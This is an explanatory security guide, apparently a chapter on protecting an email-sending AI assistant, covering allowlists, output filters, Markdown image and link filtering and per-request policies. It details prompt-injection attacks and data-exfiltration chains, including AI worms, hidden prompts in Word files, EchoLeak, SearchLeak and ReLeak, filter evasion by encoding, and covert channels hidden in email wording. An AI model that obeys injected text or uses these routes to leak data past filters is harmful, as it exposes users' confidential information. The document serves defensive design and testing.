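Allowing email only to known contacts won't stop such a worm, because it spreads by writing to known contacts. A list that permits only company.example would keep the worm from emailing itself outside the company, but the worm could still reach every colleague's assistant. If the list also includes suppliers and customers, the worm can spread between companies through permitted mail. The experiment showed that this is feasible, but it isn't evidence that a worm is spreading on public email systems.

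Later papers describe other ways a worm could spread. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) outlines a worm for Google's Gemini assistant that would take contacts from the victim's emails and target them next. The paper demonstrates the email theft this would build on, but presents the worm only as a possibility. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an infected agent adds the attack to its standing instructions, which load at the start of every session, then spreads it through messages in shared channels.

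Files can also carry a self-copying prompt. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports a test by Håkon Måløy in which hidden text in a Word document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a new report. Copilot also copied the hidden text into that report, in small white type. Måløy then used the infected report, without the original document, as the source for the next quarter's draft. Copilot halved the figures again and copied the hidden text into that draft.

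This attack spreads slowly because each step requires someone to start another drafting or editing session with an infected file. It has also been hard to fix. Microsoft first blocked the original wording, then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says a reworded version succeeded on GPT-5.6 a day later, and that such attacks still worked when he published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after reporting them. The Hacker News mentions no known use by criminals.

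Maria could email such a report to ten colleagues in good faith, and the recipient check would correctly approve all ten. An allowlist controls only which addresses the assistant can send to, but confidentiality depends on who ends up reading the data and what happens when they open it. Before adding an address, a developer therefore needs to know who receives its mail and which software will process it.

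## Filters that read the outgoing text

When Maria's assistant writes to Tom, the recipient check approves the message whatever it contains, so only a filter on the text can protect the content. Suppose the assistant can search a document that contains the warehouse gate code, 48213907, which the company doesn't want in any email. A developer can choose from four main kinds of text filter, from a simple search to a second language model.

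### Four kinds of filter

An exact match searches the message for the secret itself. It takes little compute and is predictable, but it protects only the secrets the developer has listed. It misses the gate code if the model puts spaces between the digits, unless the filter removes spaces first. It rarely blocks a harmless message as long as the secret is a random string. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) studied an online game in which players try to get a password, such as the English word "impeccable", out of a language model. At one level, about 5% of GPT-4's answers to harmless questions contained the password as an ordinary word, and an exact match would have blocked them all.

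A pattern describes the format of a secret, such as eight digits in a row. It can catch codes that nobody listed, but it also blocks a delivery date written as 14032026. Card numbers are easier to recognise because their last digit is calculated from the others, so a filter can rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. A pattern for digits misses a number written out in words, and no pattern can describe the company's negotiating position.

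Most of a filter's alarms can be false even when it rarely flags an honest message. Before publishing their data, Pfister and colleagues ran a detector for phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar details over about 280,000 of the players' prompts. It flagged around 700, but only 33 remained after a language model and then a person checked them. About 95% of the alarms were false, although they affected only 0.24% of the prompts. The developers had tuned this detector to miss as little as possible, and it was run on typed prompts rather than emails. But real secrets are also rare in outgoing mail, so most of a mail filter's alarms can be false too.

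A classifier trained on labelled examples scores each message, and the filter blocks any message that scores above a threshold set by the developer. The classifier can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. It tends to miss leaks that differ from its training examples, and it may block legitimate messages on the same subject as the secret, such as a reminder to change the gate code. Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also blocks more legitimate messages.

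The most flexible filter is a second language model used as a judge. The developer describes in plain language what it should look for, and can also give it the secret, Maria's request and the emails the assistant has read. It may detect that an odd list of words spells the gate code. But it is slower and more expensive than the other filters, and text in the message can mislead it just as it can mislead the assistant. In the Gandalf game, the judge was the same model as the one it was checking, which Pfister and colleagues think left both open to the same attacks.

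### Why tests make filters look stronger than they are

A developer who wants to protect the gate code will probably test the filter with an email that contains it. Any of these filters should catch that email, but the test doesn't show whether the filter would catch the same information if it were translated, paraphrased, encoded or split across several messages.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared ways of detecting attempts to make a model reveal passwords and access keys. They found that encoding the output weakened the detectors that read text. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of leaks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

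| Method | F1 score | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.51 | 8% |
| Near match | 0.62 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.79 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard, a general safety classifier | 0.73 | 18% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.99 | 1.5% |

The method in the last row examines the model's internal activity before the model writes anything, so disguising the output does much less to hide a secret. It requires access to that activity, which a company doesn't have if it rents a model from a cloud service. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary, and the near-perfect score comes from a controlled test in which they knew where the secrets were.

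Another kind of filter measures how much of an answer overlaps with the private text. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one and found that it reduced leaks but could not eliminate them. Leaks are even harder to detect when the information is divided among several answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that someone can often infer forbidden knowledge from permitted answers, so developers should assess what a reader could work out from all the answers together. It adds that any proper defence will make the model less useful to honest users.

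Accidental leaks are much easier to stop than deliberate ones. If the assistant quotes the gate code because it was in a document about deliveries, nobody has disguised the code, so even a filter that searches for the exact text will catch it. Good results in ordinary use may therefore show only that a filter catches accidental leaks.

### Can any filter on meaning be complete?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that better classifiers can't solve this problem. Their main proof concerns filters that judge the meaning of a model's output, and it depends on three assumptions:

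1. The model can disguise its output with any reversible rule, such as a cipher, if someone instructs it to.
2. The reader may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't know which rule the reader has in mind.
3. A disguise doesn't make a forbidden message acceptable. If the gate code is forbidden, so is an encrypted version that the reader can decrypt.

Suppose a filter permits "The delivery arrives on Tuesday" and forbids a message with the gate code. A reversible rule can swap these two messages. If the reader is using that rule, the sentence about Tuesday conveys the gate code, so the filter should forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other message the filter permits, so a filter that satisfies all three assumptions must either forbid everything or permit everything.

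Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can recognise all malicious code. They rely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no method can determine from the text of every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also has little bearing on an email about a delivery.

A filter that checks only the form of each message can fail too, because a reader can combine several permitted messages. Even if the filter permits only two sentences, the model can leak a secret in binary by sending one sentence for each 0 and the other for each 1.

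The proof shows that a filter can't be guaranteed to catch every leak, but a developer also needs to know how often leaks get through and how much effort they take. The proof assumes that a model can apply any rule, which was too generous in 2023. Glukhov and colleagues note that models made arithmetic mistakes, but they expected that tools for running code would help. Models have improved greatly since then, so the assumption is now more realistic.

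A better objection is that the supplier has to tell Maria's assistant which rule to use, normally in the same email that carries the injection, so a filter that reads the incoming and outgoing emails together might detect that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof about outputs doesn't cover filters that also read the input, and they didn't study filters that inspect the model's internals. They still expect filters on both input and output to be vulnerable to secrets sent in pieces.

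*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) identifies a natural setting in which output filtering is computationally intractable, meaning that it would take an unrealistic amount of computing. The result concerns what a filter can guarantee and doesn't predict how often ordinary attackers will succeed.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and, where possible, limiting output to a small set of approved messages. One of their examples for an email assistant is a fixed sentence for requesting a meeting, with slots for the name, date and topic. Such templates are restrictive, but they reduce how much hidden information an email can carry.

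### Eight digits in seven emails

An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, so it holds log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6 bits of information. Suppose each email uses one of four greetings and one of four closings, giving 16 harmless-looking combinations. The choice of combination carries log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Six emails can carry only 24 bits, but seven can carry 28, which is enough for a reader who knows the scheme to recover the whole code. A filter that checks each email separately would find nothing wrong, because the code doesn't appear in any of them.

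In general, *n* emails with *k* possible forms each can carry

*n* × log₂ *k*

bits. The table shows how limits on the number of emails and on their wording affect the gate code.

| Limit | Emails | Forms per email | Bits | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Three emails | 3 | 16 | 12 | About 24,400 |
| Two approved wordings | 7 | 2 | 7 | About 781,000 |
| Both limits | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12.5 million |
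| One approved wording | 7 | 1 | 0 | 100 million |

With two approved wordings and no limit on the number of emails, the code would still get out after 27 emails. Even a single approved wording can leak a little information, because the assistant can choose whether and when to send it. Template slots can leak information too. If the model can fill a slot with any of 30 dates, the date alone can carry almost 5 bits, so the application should take the date from the order system instead.

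Limiting the recipients is more effective than either of these limits if it keeps the attacker from seeing any of the emails. The emails then can't carry any information to the attacker, whatever the assistant writes. But if the attacker can read several permitted mailboxes, the choice of mailbox also carries information. Four mailboxes would add 2 bits to each email, and five emails would then be enough to send the gate code.

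A cap of 200 emails a day, as Nylas suggests, would not stop a seven-email leak, but it would slow the leak of a long document. At 8 bits per character, a 10,000-character extract from the purchase contract holds 80,000 bits. Sending it at 4 bits per email would take 20,000 emails, or 100 days at the cap. Compression would shorten this, but the scheme is far better suited to codes, passwords and prices than to whole documents. Sixteen forms is a cautious figure, because an assistant that can write whole paragraphs freely could hide the entire gate code in one email.

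Chauhan and Revankar built a monitor for slow leaks of this kind. It estimates how many bits each answer reveals about the secret, adds up the estimates over a conversation and blocks further answers when the total reaches a budget. In a test on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, it detected attacks missed by detectors that check one turn at a time. But the estimate can be lower than the true leak, so staying within the budget doesn't guarantee that the secret is safe.

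### The 2024 SaTML competition

The largest public contests over output filters used models that are now old. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one held at a conference on security and machine learning. Teams defended a random six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. They could add instructions to the prompt and filter the output with Python code, a second model, or both. The organisers rejected defences that made the model much worse at ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 entries.

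Teams then attacked each other's defences in 137,063 chats. Only 4% of the chats led to the secret, but all 44 defences failed at least once. The defenders knew exactly which six-character string they had to protect. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder when the protected information is less well defined, such as data about other customers.

The winning teams' code filters removed the secret and common variations, such as changes of case. Attackers got past them by having the model describe the characters in some other form. Longer chats also succeeded more often, at about 10% when the attacker sent four or more messages and about 3% when the attacker sent one, although attackers may simply have continued the chats that were going well.

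Some attackers confirmed guesses at the secret by checking whether the filter responded differently when the real one appeared. The developer of an email assistant can largely prevent this by making sure a blocked message produces no bounce or automatic reply to outsiders. The supplier then can't tell whether the filter blocked an email or the assistant never wrote one.

GPT-3.5 was better at following the defenders' instructions, but six of the seven best defences used Llama-2. One team attributed this to GPT-3.5's ability to follow more complicated instructions for disguising the secret once it complied with an attacker. Llama-2 complied more easily but usually changed the secret only slightly, so a filter could catch it. This supports Glukhov and colleagues' assumption about what models can do and suggests that output filters may get weaker as models become more capable.

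The winning defences also used decoys, which are false secrets placed beside the real one. Chauhan and Revankar use decoys as an alarm, because a decoy in the output shows that something has gone wrong. If there are *m* real secrets and *k* decoys, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of picking a decoy is *k*/(*m* + *k*). Four decoys beside one gate code give an 80% chance of raising the alarm, provided that the filter recognises the decoy. In the competition the decoys never changed, so attackers learned to recognise them and told the model to ignore them.

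### The Gandalf study

Pfister and colleagues studied players of Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera. They randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and varied the order of the defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in October and November 2024.

One level used a word match that blocked any answer containing the password and any player's message containing "password" or "secret". Another used a second model as a judge. In both levels, the chatbot also had instructions not to reveal the password. To measure false alarms, the researchers used 1,000 ordinary chat prompts and 60 borderline ones, which were legitimate requests on subjects such as ciphers and password safety. These results come from the version of the game with a general-purpose chatbot.

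| Defence and model | Attackers who failed | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word match, GPT-3.5 | 52% | 8.7% | 28% |
| Word match, GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Word match, GPT-4 | 43% | 3.4% | 26% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 15% | 6.5% | 14% |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The word match blocked many more honest prompts, mainly because it banned common words in the players' messages. On GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, the judge blocked few honest prompts but also stopped somewhat fewer attackers. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the methods from these results, because they put more work into some defences than others. The failure rates are also rough, because they include players who got bored and left, which makes the filters look stronger. On the other hand, everyone at these levels had already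 beaten an easier level, which makes the filters look weaker.

Combining defences helped, because each caught attacks that another missed. When the researchers replayed attacks against the word match, the judge and a long defensive prompt, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three.

Ending the session after three blocked messages helped even more. It stopped 75% of a set of attacks whose final, successful attempt got past all three defences, because the attackers had usually triggered the filter earlier while looking for a version that worked. An email assistant could similarly suspend outgoing mail after three blocked messages until a person has looked at them.

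This is practical only if false alarms are rare enough. With all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini, 2.2% of ordinary prompts and 32% of borderline ones triggered a block. If the errors are independent, a session of ten prompts would reach three blocks about once in 900 sessions when the prompts are ordinary, and in about two of every three sessions when they are borderline. Maria's company could accept the first rate, but a security team that writes about passwords all day would have to turn the rule off.

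### Newer classifiers and their false alarms

The best recent results for output classifiers come from Anthropic, which uses them to stop its models from helping people make weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past the output classifier by having the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. The answer then looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request.

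The new design uses a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. These counts are too small to be more than weak evidence that the new design is stronger. If both designs were equally strong, a result at least this good for the new one would still occur about a quarter of the time.

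The final version adds a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts did find such a method for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system.

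Disguising an answer can also make it less accurate. Two methods of getting past the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. So even when attackers get around a filter, it can still protect against complex harmful instructions, because the disguised answer may be wrong. It protects the gate code much less, since copying eight digits takes hardly any skill.

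These are Anthropic's own figures, and the low rate of false alarms probably wouldn't carry over to business mail. Instructions for making weapons are rare in ordinary conversations and don't resemble most of them, but a confidential price looks much like one that Maria is supposed to send.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found a much higher false-positive rate when it tested an output filter for harmful content on eight models. When the models worked as agents that retrieved web pages, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 5% but wrongly flagged harmless content 21–25% of the time. Without retrieval, the false-positive rate was 7–9%. The researchers applied the filter to answers the models had already written, so attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

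If an assistant sends 200 honest emails a day, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly block one every ten days. A rate of 8% would block 16 a day, and 25% would block 50. If Maria has to review 50 blocked emails a day, she will soon approve them without reading them.

None of these tests used the outgoing mail of a business assistant, so a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on the company's own messages. Rates from other kinds of text are a poor substitute. For detectors on incoming content, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that false alarms on ordinary text didn't predict false alarms on the output of tools. The dry run that Nylas recommends is a convenient time to measure the rate, because the filter can record what it would have blocked without delaying any mail. The developer should also include test leaks that have been translated, reworded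 or split into parts.

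## Filters on links and images

A text filter on send_email checks the text of the assistant's emails, but the assistant also writes answers that appear in Maria's chat window. Displaying an answer can deliver data to an outsider even if the application has no email tool. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can't send email or fill in web forms on its own, unlike Copilot Cowork, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. But between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published three reports on ways to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, most of which used images or links.

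### How an image address carries data

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. An image in Markdown is a web address with a few marks around it. The chat window turns this text into an image element, and Maria's browser then requests the picture from the server at that address.

The domain in the address determines which server receives the request, and the browser sends that server the rest of the address too. Suppose an injected instruction gets the model to write an image address on the attacker's domain, with the warehouse gate code as the file name. The browser asks the attacker's server for a file called 48213907, and the server records the request in its log. The attacker doesn't need a picture there, because the request delivers the code. A link works the same way, except that Maria has to click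 it.

This route can carry far more data than the coded greetings described earlier. Browsers accept addresses of at least 2,000 characters, so five or six images could carry a 10,000-character extract from the purchase contract.

Willison (2024) described this weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, and listed five earlier products that had it, including ChatGPT and Google Bard. In his view, any chat interface has this weakness if it displays Markdown images and the model receives both private data and untrusted text. GitHub fixed Copilot Chat by no longer displaying images from untrusted domains.

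### What the usual filters assume

A developer can block images and links at several points between the model and the screen.

A link filter has to recognise everything in the model's answer that the chat window will turn into a link or an image. Markdown has several ways to write each, so a filter that looks only for the most common one can miss the others.

A content security policy gives the browser a list of permitted domains. The browser checks each image request against this list, so the check doesn't depend on how the model wrote the image markup. But the policy controls only what the browser does for that page. If a listed server passes the data on to another server, the browser can't detect or prevent it. A rule for images also doesn't stop a user from clicking a link.

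HTML cleaning either removes markup that a browser would act on, such as an image tag, or converts it to plain text so that the user sees the tag's characters instead of a picture. This works only if the code cleans the text before the browser processes it.

Microsoft used all three kinds of filter in Copilot, and each of these assumptions failed at least once.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

The security start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak on 11 June 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim doesn't have to click anything. The attacker sends an email, and the attack begins when the victim later asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve that email.

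*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers got past each safeguard. One was a Microsoft classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. The researchers wrote their instructions as if to the email's recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the email through.

Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual Markdown link syntax. Markdown also lets an author put a label in the text and the address elsewhere, and the filter missed links and images written that way. Nodemailer's address-parsing flaws were the same kind of error, in which a check and the software after it interpreted the same text differently.

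The content security policy still stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, 11 of them wildcards, and almost all belong to Microsoft services. The researchers searched these services for one that would contact an outside server on request, a process Ravia describes as "tedious digging".

Two Microsoft functions could be used to get around the policy that limited where the browser could load images from. The SharePoint function fetched content from another website, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams function also fetched outside content and required no action by the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.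 Reddy and Gujral's (2025) case study of the attack, *EchoLeak*, describes this as the abuse of a Teams proxy, a server that fetches things on behalf of others.

The attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats. The researchers repeated the instructions in one long email, under headings for common office topics such as leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it more often. A length limit on retrieved emails would have hindered this version, although Ravia notes that an attacker could send several emails instead. The researchers also included an instruction, worded as if for a human reader, never to refer to the email, and Copilot then left it out of the sources it cited.

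Microsoft fixed the flaw and, according to Ravia, confirmed that no customers had been affected. Ravia doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. He says that, as far as Aim knew, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Aim had a reason to stress the danger because it sold software to protect against such attacks, but Ravia's account of each failed filter is specific.

### SearchLeak, June 2026

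A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, described a different way to attack Copilot's search page for businesses. The attack started when the victim clicked a link to a real Microsoft address. The link contained a search query written by the attacker, and Copilot treated it as a request from the user and followed the instructions in it.

A character limit on user input could cover this query, because the query arrives in the same place as a typed request. But the limit wouldn't have helped much, because the example instruction Varonis published is about 230 characters long and would fit within a 500-character limit.

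The instruction was for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. To guard against dangerous HTML, Microsoft placed each finished answer inside markers that make a browser display markup as plain text. But Copilot streams its answers, so the page shows text while the model is still writing. During that time, the browser treated the image tag as a real image and requested it. Microsoft's code added the markers only after the request had gone out. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first.

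The content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so Varonis used Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one on the web, which it fetches from an address the user supplies. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the subject line in the address. The policy didn't apply to that second request because it came from Bing's servers.

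The EchoLeak researchers had published the policy a year earlier, and it already listed Bing. Microsoft may have fixed only the Teams function the researchers used, without checking whether other listed services could do the same thing, but its reasoning isn't public.

The attacker could reach whatever the victim could, including emails, calendar entries and company files. Subject lines alone can be valuable, because many services put sign-in codes in them. These codes often stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, so a thief who reads one in that time can use it.

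Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to The Next Web, Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale, because the victim had to click.

Varonis had used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack it called Reprompt, which it reported in August 2025 and Microsoft patched in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique then worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

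### ReLeak, December 2026

The team that found EchoLeak studied Copilot again after the network-security company Cato Networks bought Aim. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click attacks. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. Infosecurity Magazine also describes all three.

The first used Bing again. Copilot put confidential information in the address of a Markdown image, and Bing fetched that address from the attacker's server. Whatever Microsoft changed after SearchLeak had not stopped Bing from passing data on this way.

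In another attack, Copilot created a document containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's systems, which process new files in the background, followed the link. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that Copilot saved the files to OneDrive or SharePoint, and that the background request could happen even after the chat had ended. A content security policy for the chat page can't block the request because it doesn't come from that page.

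The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to write and run Python code, so it needed neither an image nor a link. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks outgoing network traffic, according to Microsoft's documentation. The researchers found ways around the block and had the code send data directly to their server.

All three attacks could expose emails, documents and financial information that the victim had permission to see. The researchers didn't try combining them, but each worked on its own, so fixing the image route would not have stopped the other two.

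The table compares the attacks. The scores are CVSS scores.

| Attack | What the victim did | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Teams or SharePoint | By June 2025 | 9.3 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Bing | By June 2026 | 6.5 |
| ReLeak, image | Used Copilot normally | Bing | 15 November 2026 | – |
| ReLeak, document | Used Copilot normally | Background file processing | 11 November 2026 | – |
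| ReLeak, code | Used Copilot normally | The code sandbox | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the Bing route stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about the attacks, the public vulnerability database had details of the sandbox flaw, but the entries for the other two were still empty. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Microsoft repaired the general weakness or only the reported examples.

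Cato said it wasn't aware of any affected customers. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statements about the earlier attacks, because Microsoft runs the services that passed on the data and can search their logs, which Cato can't do. The victims would also have had little to notice.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the renewed use of Bing to get data out supports their conclusion.

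### Why a listed domain can still leak data

In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser enforced the content security policy correctly, but the policy's list of allowed domains was flawed. Microsoft listed domains because it trusted their owner, which was usually Microsoft, but the safety of a request depends on what the server does with it. A domain allowlist therefore permits whatever anyone can make a listed service do, including through functions its developers added for unrelated reasons.

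The clearest case is a service that fetches outside addresses on request. If an attacker can make such a service send requests of their choosing, the flaw is called server-side request forgery. The functions were useful, since Bing had to fetch a picture to search for similar ones. But someone who adds bing.com to an allowlist so that Copilot can show pictures from search results is unlikely to think that image search could be used to send messages.

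Shared hosting causes a similar problem. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) discusses lists that control which servers an AI agent's code can contact, but its examples also apply to image lists. A developer might permit `*.amazonaws.com` to reach one storage folder at Amazon, but any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create a folder under that domain. Wildcards for email recipients are risky for the same reason. EchoLeak's SharePoint route depended on a policy that permitted every customer's SharePoint site, including the researchers' own.

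An exact domain can have the same weakness. Organisations often permit docs.google.com so that an assistant can open their documents, but it also hosts Google Forms. An attacker can create a form, and a link to that form can carry data in its address. The domain's good reputation doesn't help, because the attacker reads the form's responses.

Domains can also change owners. ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant that the security company Noma published in September 2025, reportedly relied on an expired domain that Salesforce's content security policy still allowed. Anyone could buy the domain and receive whatever the assistant put in the address of an image there. A list can become unsafe even if nobody edits it, so someone has to check regularly that each domain still belongs to the expected owner.

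PromptArmor suggests several questions to ask before adding a domain. Can customers get their own addresses under it? Will it accept data sent with an attacker's account key, or store submissions where an attacker can read them? Does someone untrustworthy control it? Varonis' findings are a reason to also ask whether the service fetches addresses that users supply. Answering that can take a lot of work for a large service, as the researchers' search through Microsoft's list showed.

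### What the filters achieved

The Copilot attacks are also evidence that these filters make theft harder. Before GitHub fixed Copilot Chat, an attacker needed only an injection and one image address to steal data. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork in May 2026 was just as direct and did not go through an allowlisted service.

That simple attack failed in ordinary Copilot. EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy. SearchLeak needed three separate flaws, and Varonis explains that the attack would have failed if any one of them had been missing, so Microsoft had several chances to stop it. The browser would never have contacted Bing if Microsoft had cleaned the answer before displaying it. Even with the image displayed early, nothing would have leaked to the attacker if Bing had refused to fetch the address.

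However, the extra difficulty lies mainly in discovering the chain. Once someone finds one that works, others can copy it and use it against every customer until Microsoft fixes it. Discovery may also be getting easier, since Cato used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts for ReLeak.

Published attacks can't show how many attempts the filters stopped, because researchers seldom report failed attacks. The filters probably deter casual attackers and slow skilled ones, which justifies keeping them. But a developer shouldn't count on a content security policy with dozens of entries to protect the purchase contract.

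### Better designs for links and images

Maria's company has an easier task than Microsoft because its assistant does much less. The safest choice is not to load any images that the model links to. Maria needs a delivery date and perhaps a link to the order, and neither requires an image from an outside server. If the assistant has to show a chart, the application can draw it using the order data and host it on its own server.

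Some applications need to show outside images, such as product photos in a supplier's email. People often suggest loading these through a proxy so that the user's browser never contacts the outside server. This hides the user's IP address, but an ordinary proxy requests any URL it receives, so it still delivers stolen data contained in the URL. The Teams function used in EchoLeak passed on data this way.

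A safer proxy never requests an address that the model wrote. The application could download the photos from an email when it arrives, before the model reads anything, and give each stored copy a random number. The model could then refer to photos only by those numbers. The supplier could not tell which photo the model chose, because Maria's browser would load the copy from the company's server. The supplier would learn from the download that the company had received the email, but the download would happen before the model saw any private data.

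The same approach works for links. The model can name an order instead of writing a web address, and the code can look up the order's page and insert the link, just as it supplies Tom's email address when the model picks "Tom, warehouse" as the recipient. If the assistant must show other links, the application can display the full web address as plain text and make Maria copy it, although a long address full of coded data might not look suspicious to her.

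Developers also need to clean the answer before the browser receives it. If the answer is streamed, the server can hold back each piece until it has determined whether the piece contains markup, and send only cleaned text. Varonis likewise advises cleaning the answer at the moment of display instead of afterwards. The code should build the page from a short list of permitted elements, such as paragraphs, lists and tables, and treat everything else as plain text. A filter that searches for known kinds of dangerous markup will fail when someone finds a kind its developer didn't know about.

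To avoid the mismatch in EchoLeak, the application should convert the Markdown once, check the resulting links and images, and display that same result.

A content security policy remains useful behind these measures, especially if it is short. Maria's application could permit images only from one server that holds the company's own icons and stored pictures, can't fetch anything from elsewhere, and doesn't let outsiders upload files or read its logs. An injected image address that got past the other checks would then be unable to send data to the attacker. Browsers can also report requests that the policy blocks, so the company could learn from a blocked image request that one of its earlier checks had failed.

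ReLeak showed that the chat page's policy doesn't cover background programs or code that the assistant runs. The company has to restrict their network access separately, by blocking all outgoing connections except the few they need. It also has to ask the same questions about each permitted service as it does about a domain in the browser's policy.

Developers can test these safeguards together by putting a unique made-up code in a test mailbox, sending the assistant hostile emails and checking every outgoing request for the code. They should check requests from the browser, the servers and the sandbox, and keep checking after the chat has closed. Searching for the exact code will miss an encoded copy, so they should also investigate any request to an unexpected server and any requested URL that changes when they change the code.

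## Rules that tie recipients to the task and the data

A fixed allowlist does not account for Maria's request or the content of the message, so it allows a forged email to Tom and blocks a legitimate one to a new supplier. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by making the check also depend on factors such as what the user asked for, where the address came from, or who may read the data in the message.

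### A recipient rule for each request

Maria's request to pass on a delivery date needs one email to one person. A rule written for that request alone could permit send_email to `tom@company.example` and nothing else. If the supplier's email contained an instruction to write to Priya in accounts, the code would block the message, even though Priya is a colleague and belongs on the company's list.

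*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google system that writes such rules. When a user makes a request, a separate call to a language model produces a policy for it. The policy lists which tools the assistant may call and what each argument must look like, with a plain-English reason for each restriction. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the policy. If a call violates the policy, the assistant receives the reason and can try something else.

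In one example, a user named Alice wants the assistant to read her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email. It permits send_email if the sender is Alice, the recipient is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent".

The model that writes the policy is given the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, but not the text of the emails. If it were given the supplier's email, an injection could cause it to treat sending email to an outside address as part of the task and write a rule allowing it, which the code would then enforce.

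The prototype trusts the names of files and folders, which can be risky. A Linux file name can usually hold 255 bytes, enough for the 45-character instruction that Liu and colleagues used. If the assistant saves attachments under the names their senders chose, a supplier could use a file name to send instructions to the policy model.

Alice's policy also shows how a generated rule can go wrong. The stated reason for the rule is that the recipient must be one of the work users in the email list, but the pattern only searches the recipient field for "@work.com", so `kim@work.com.outside.example` would pass. The search for "urgent" is case-sensitive, so a reply with the subject "URGENT: server down" would fail. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts or automated checks to confirm that each rule matches its reason. A safer design would let the model choose people from the address book and have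 tested code build an exact-match rule from their addresses.

### Where the address came from

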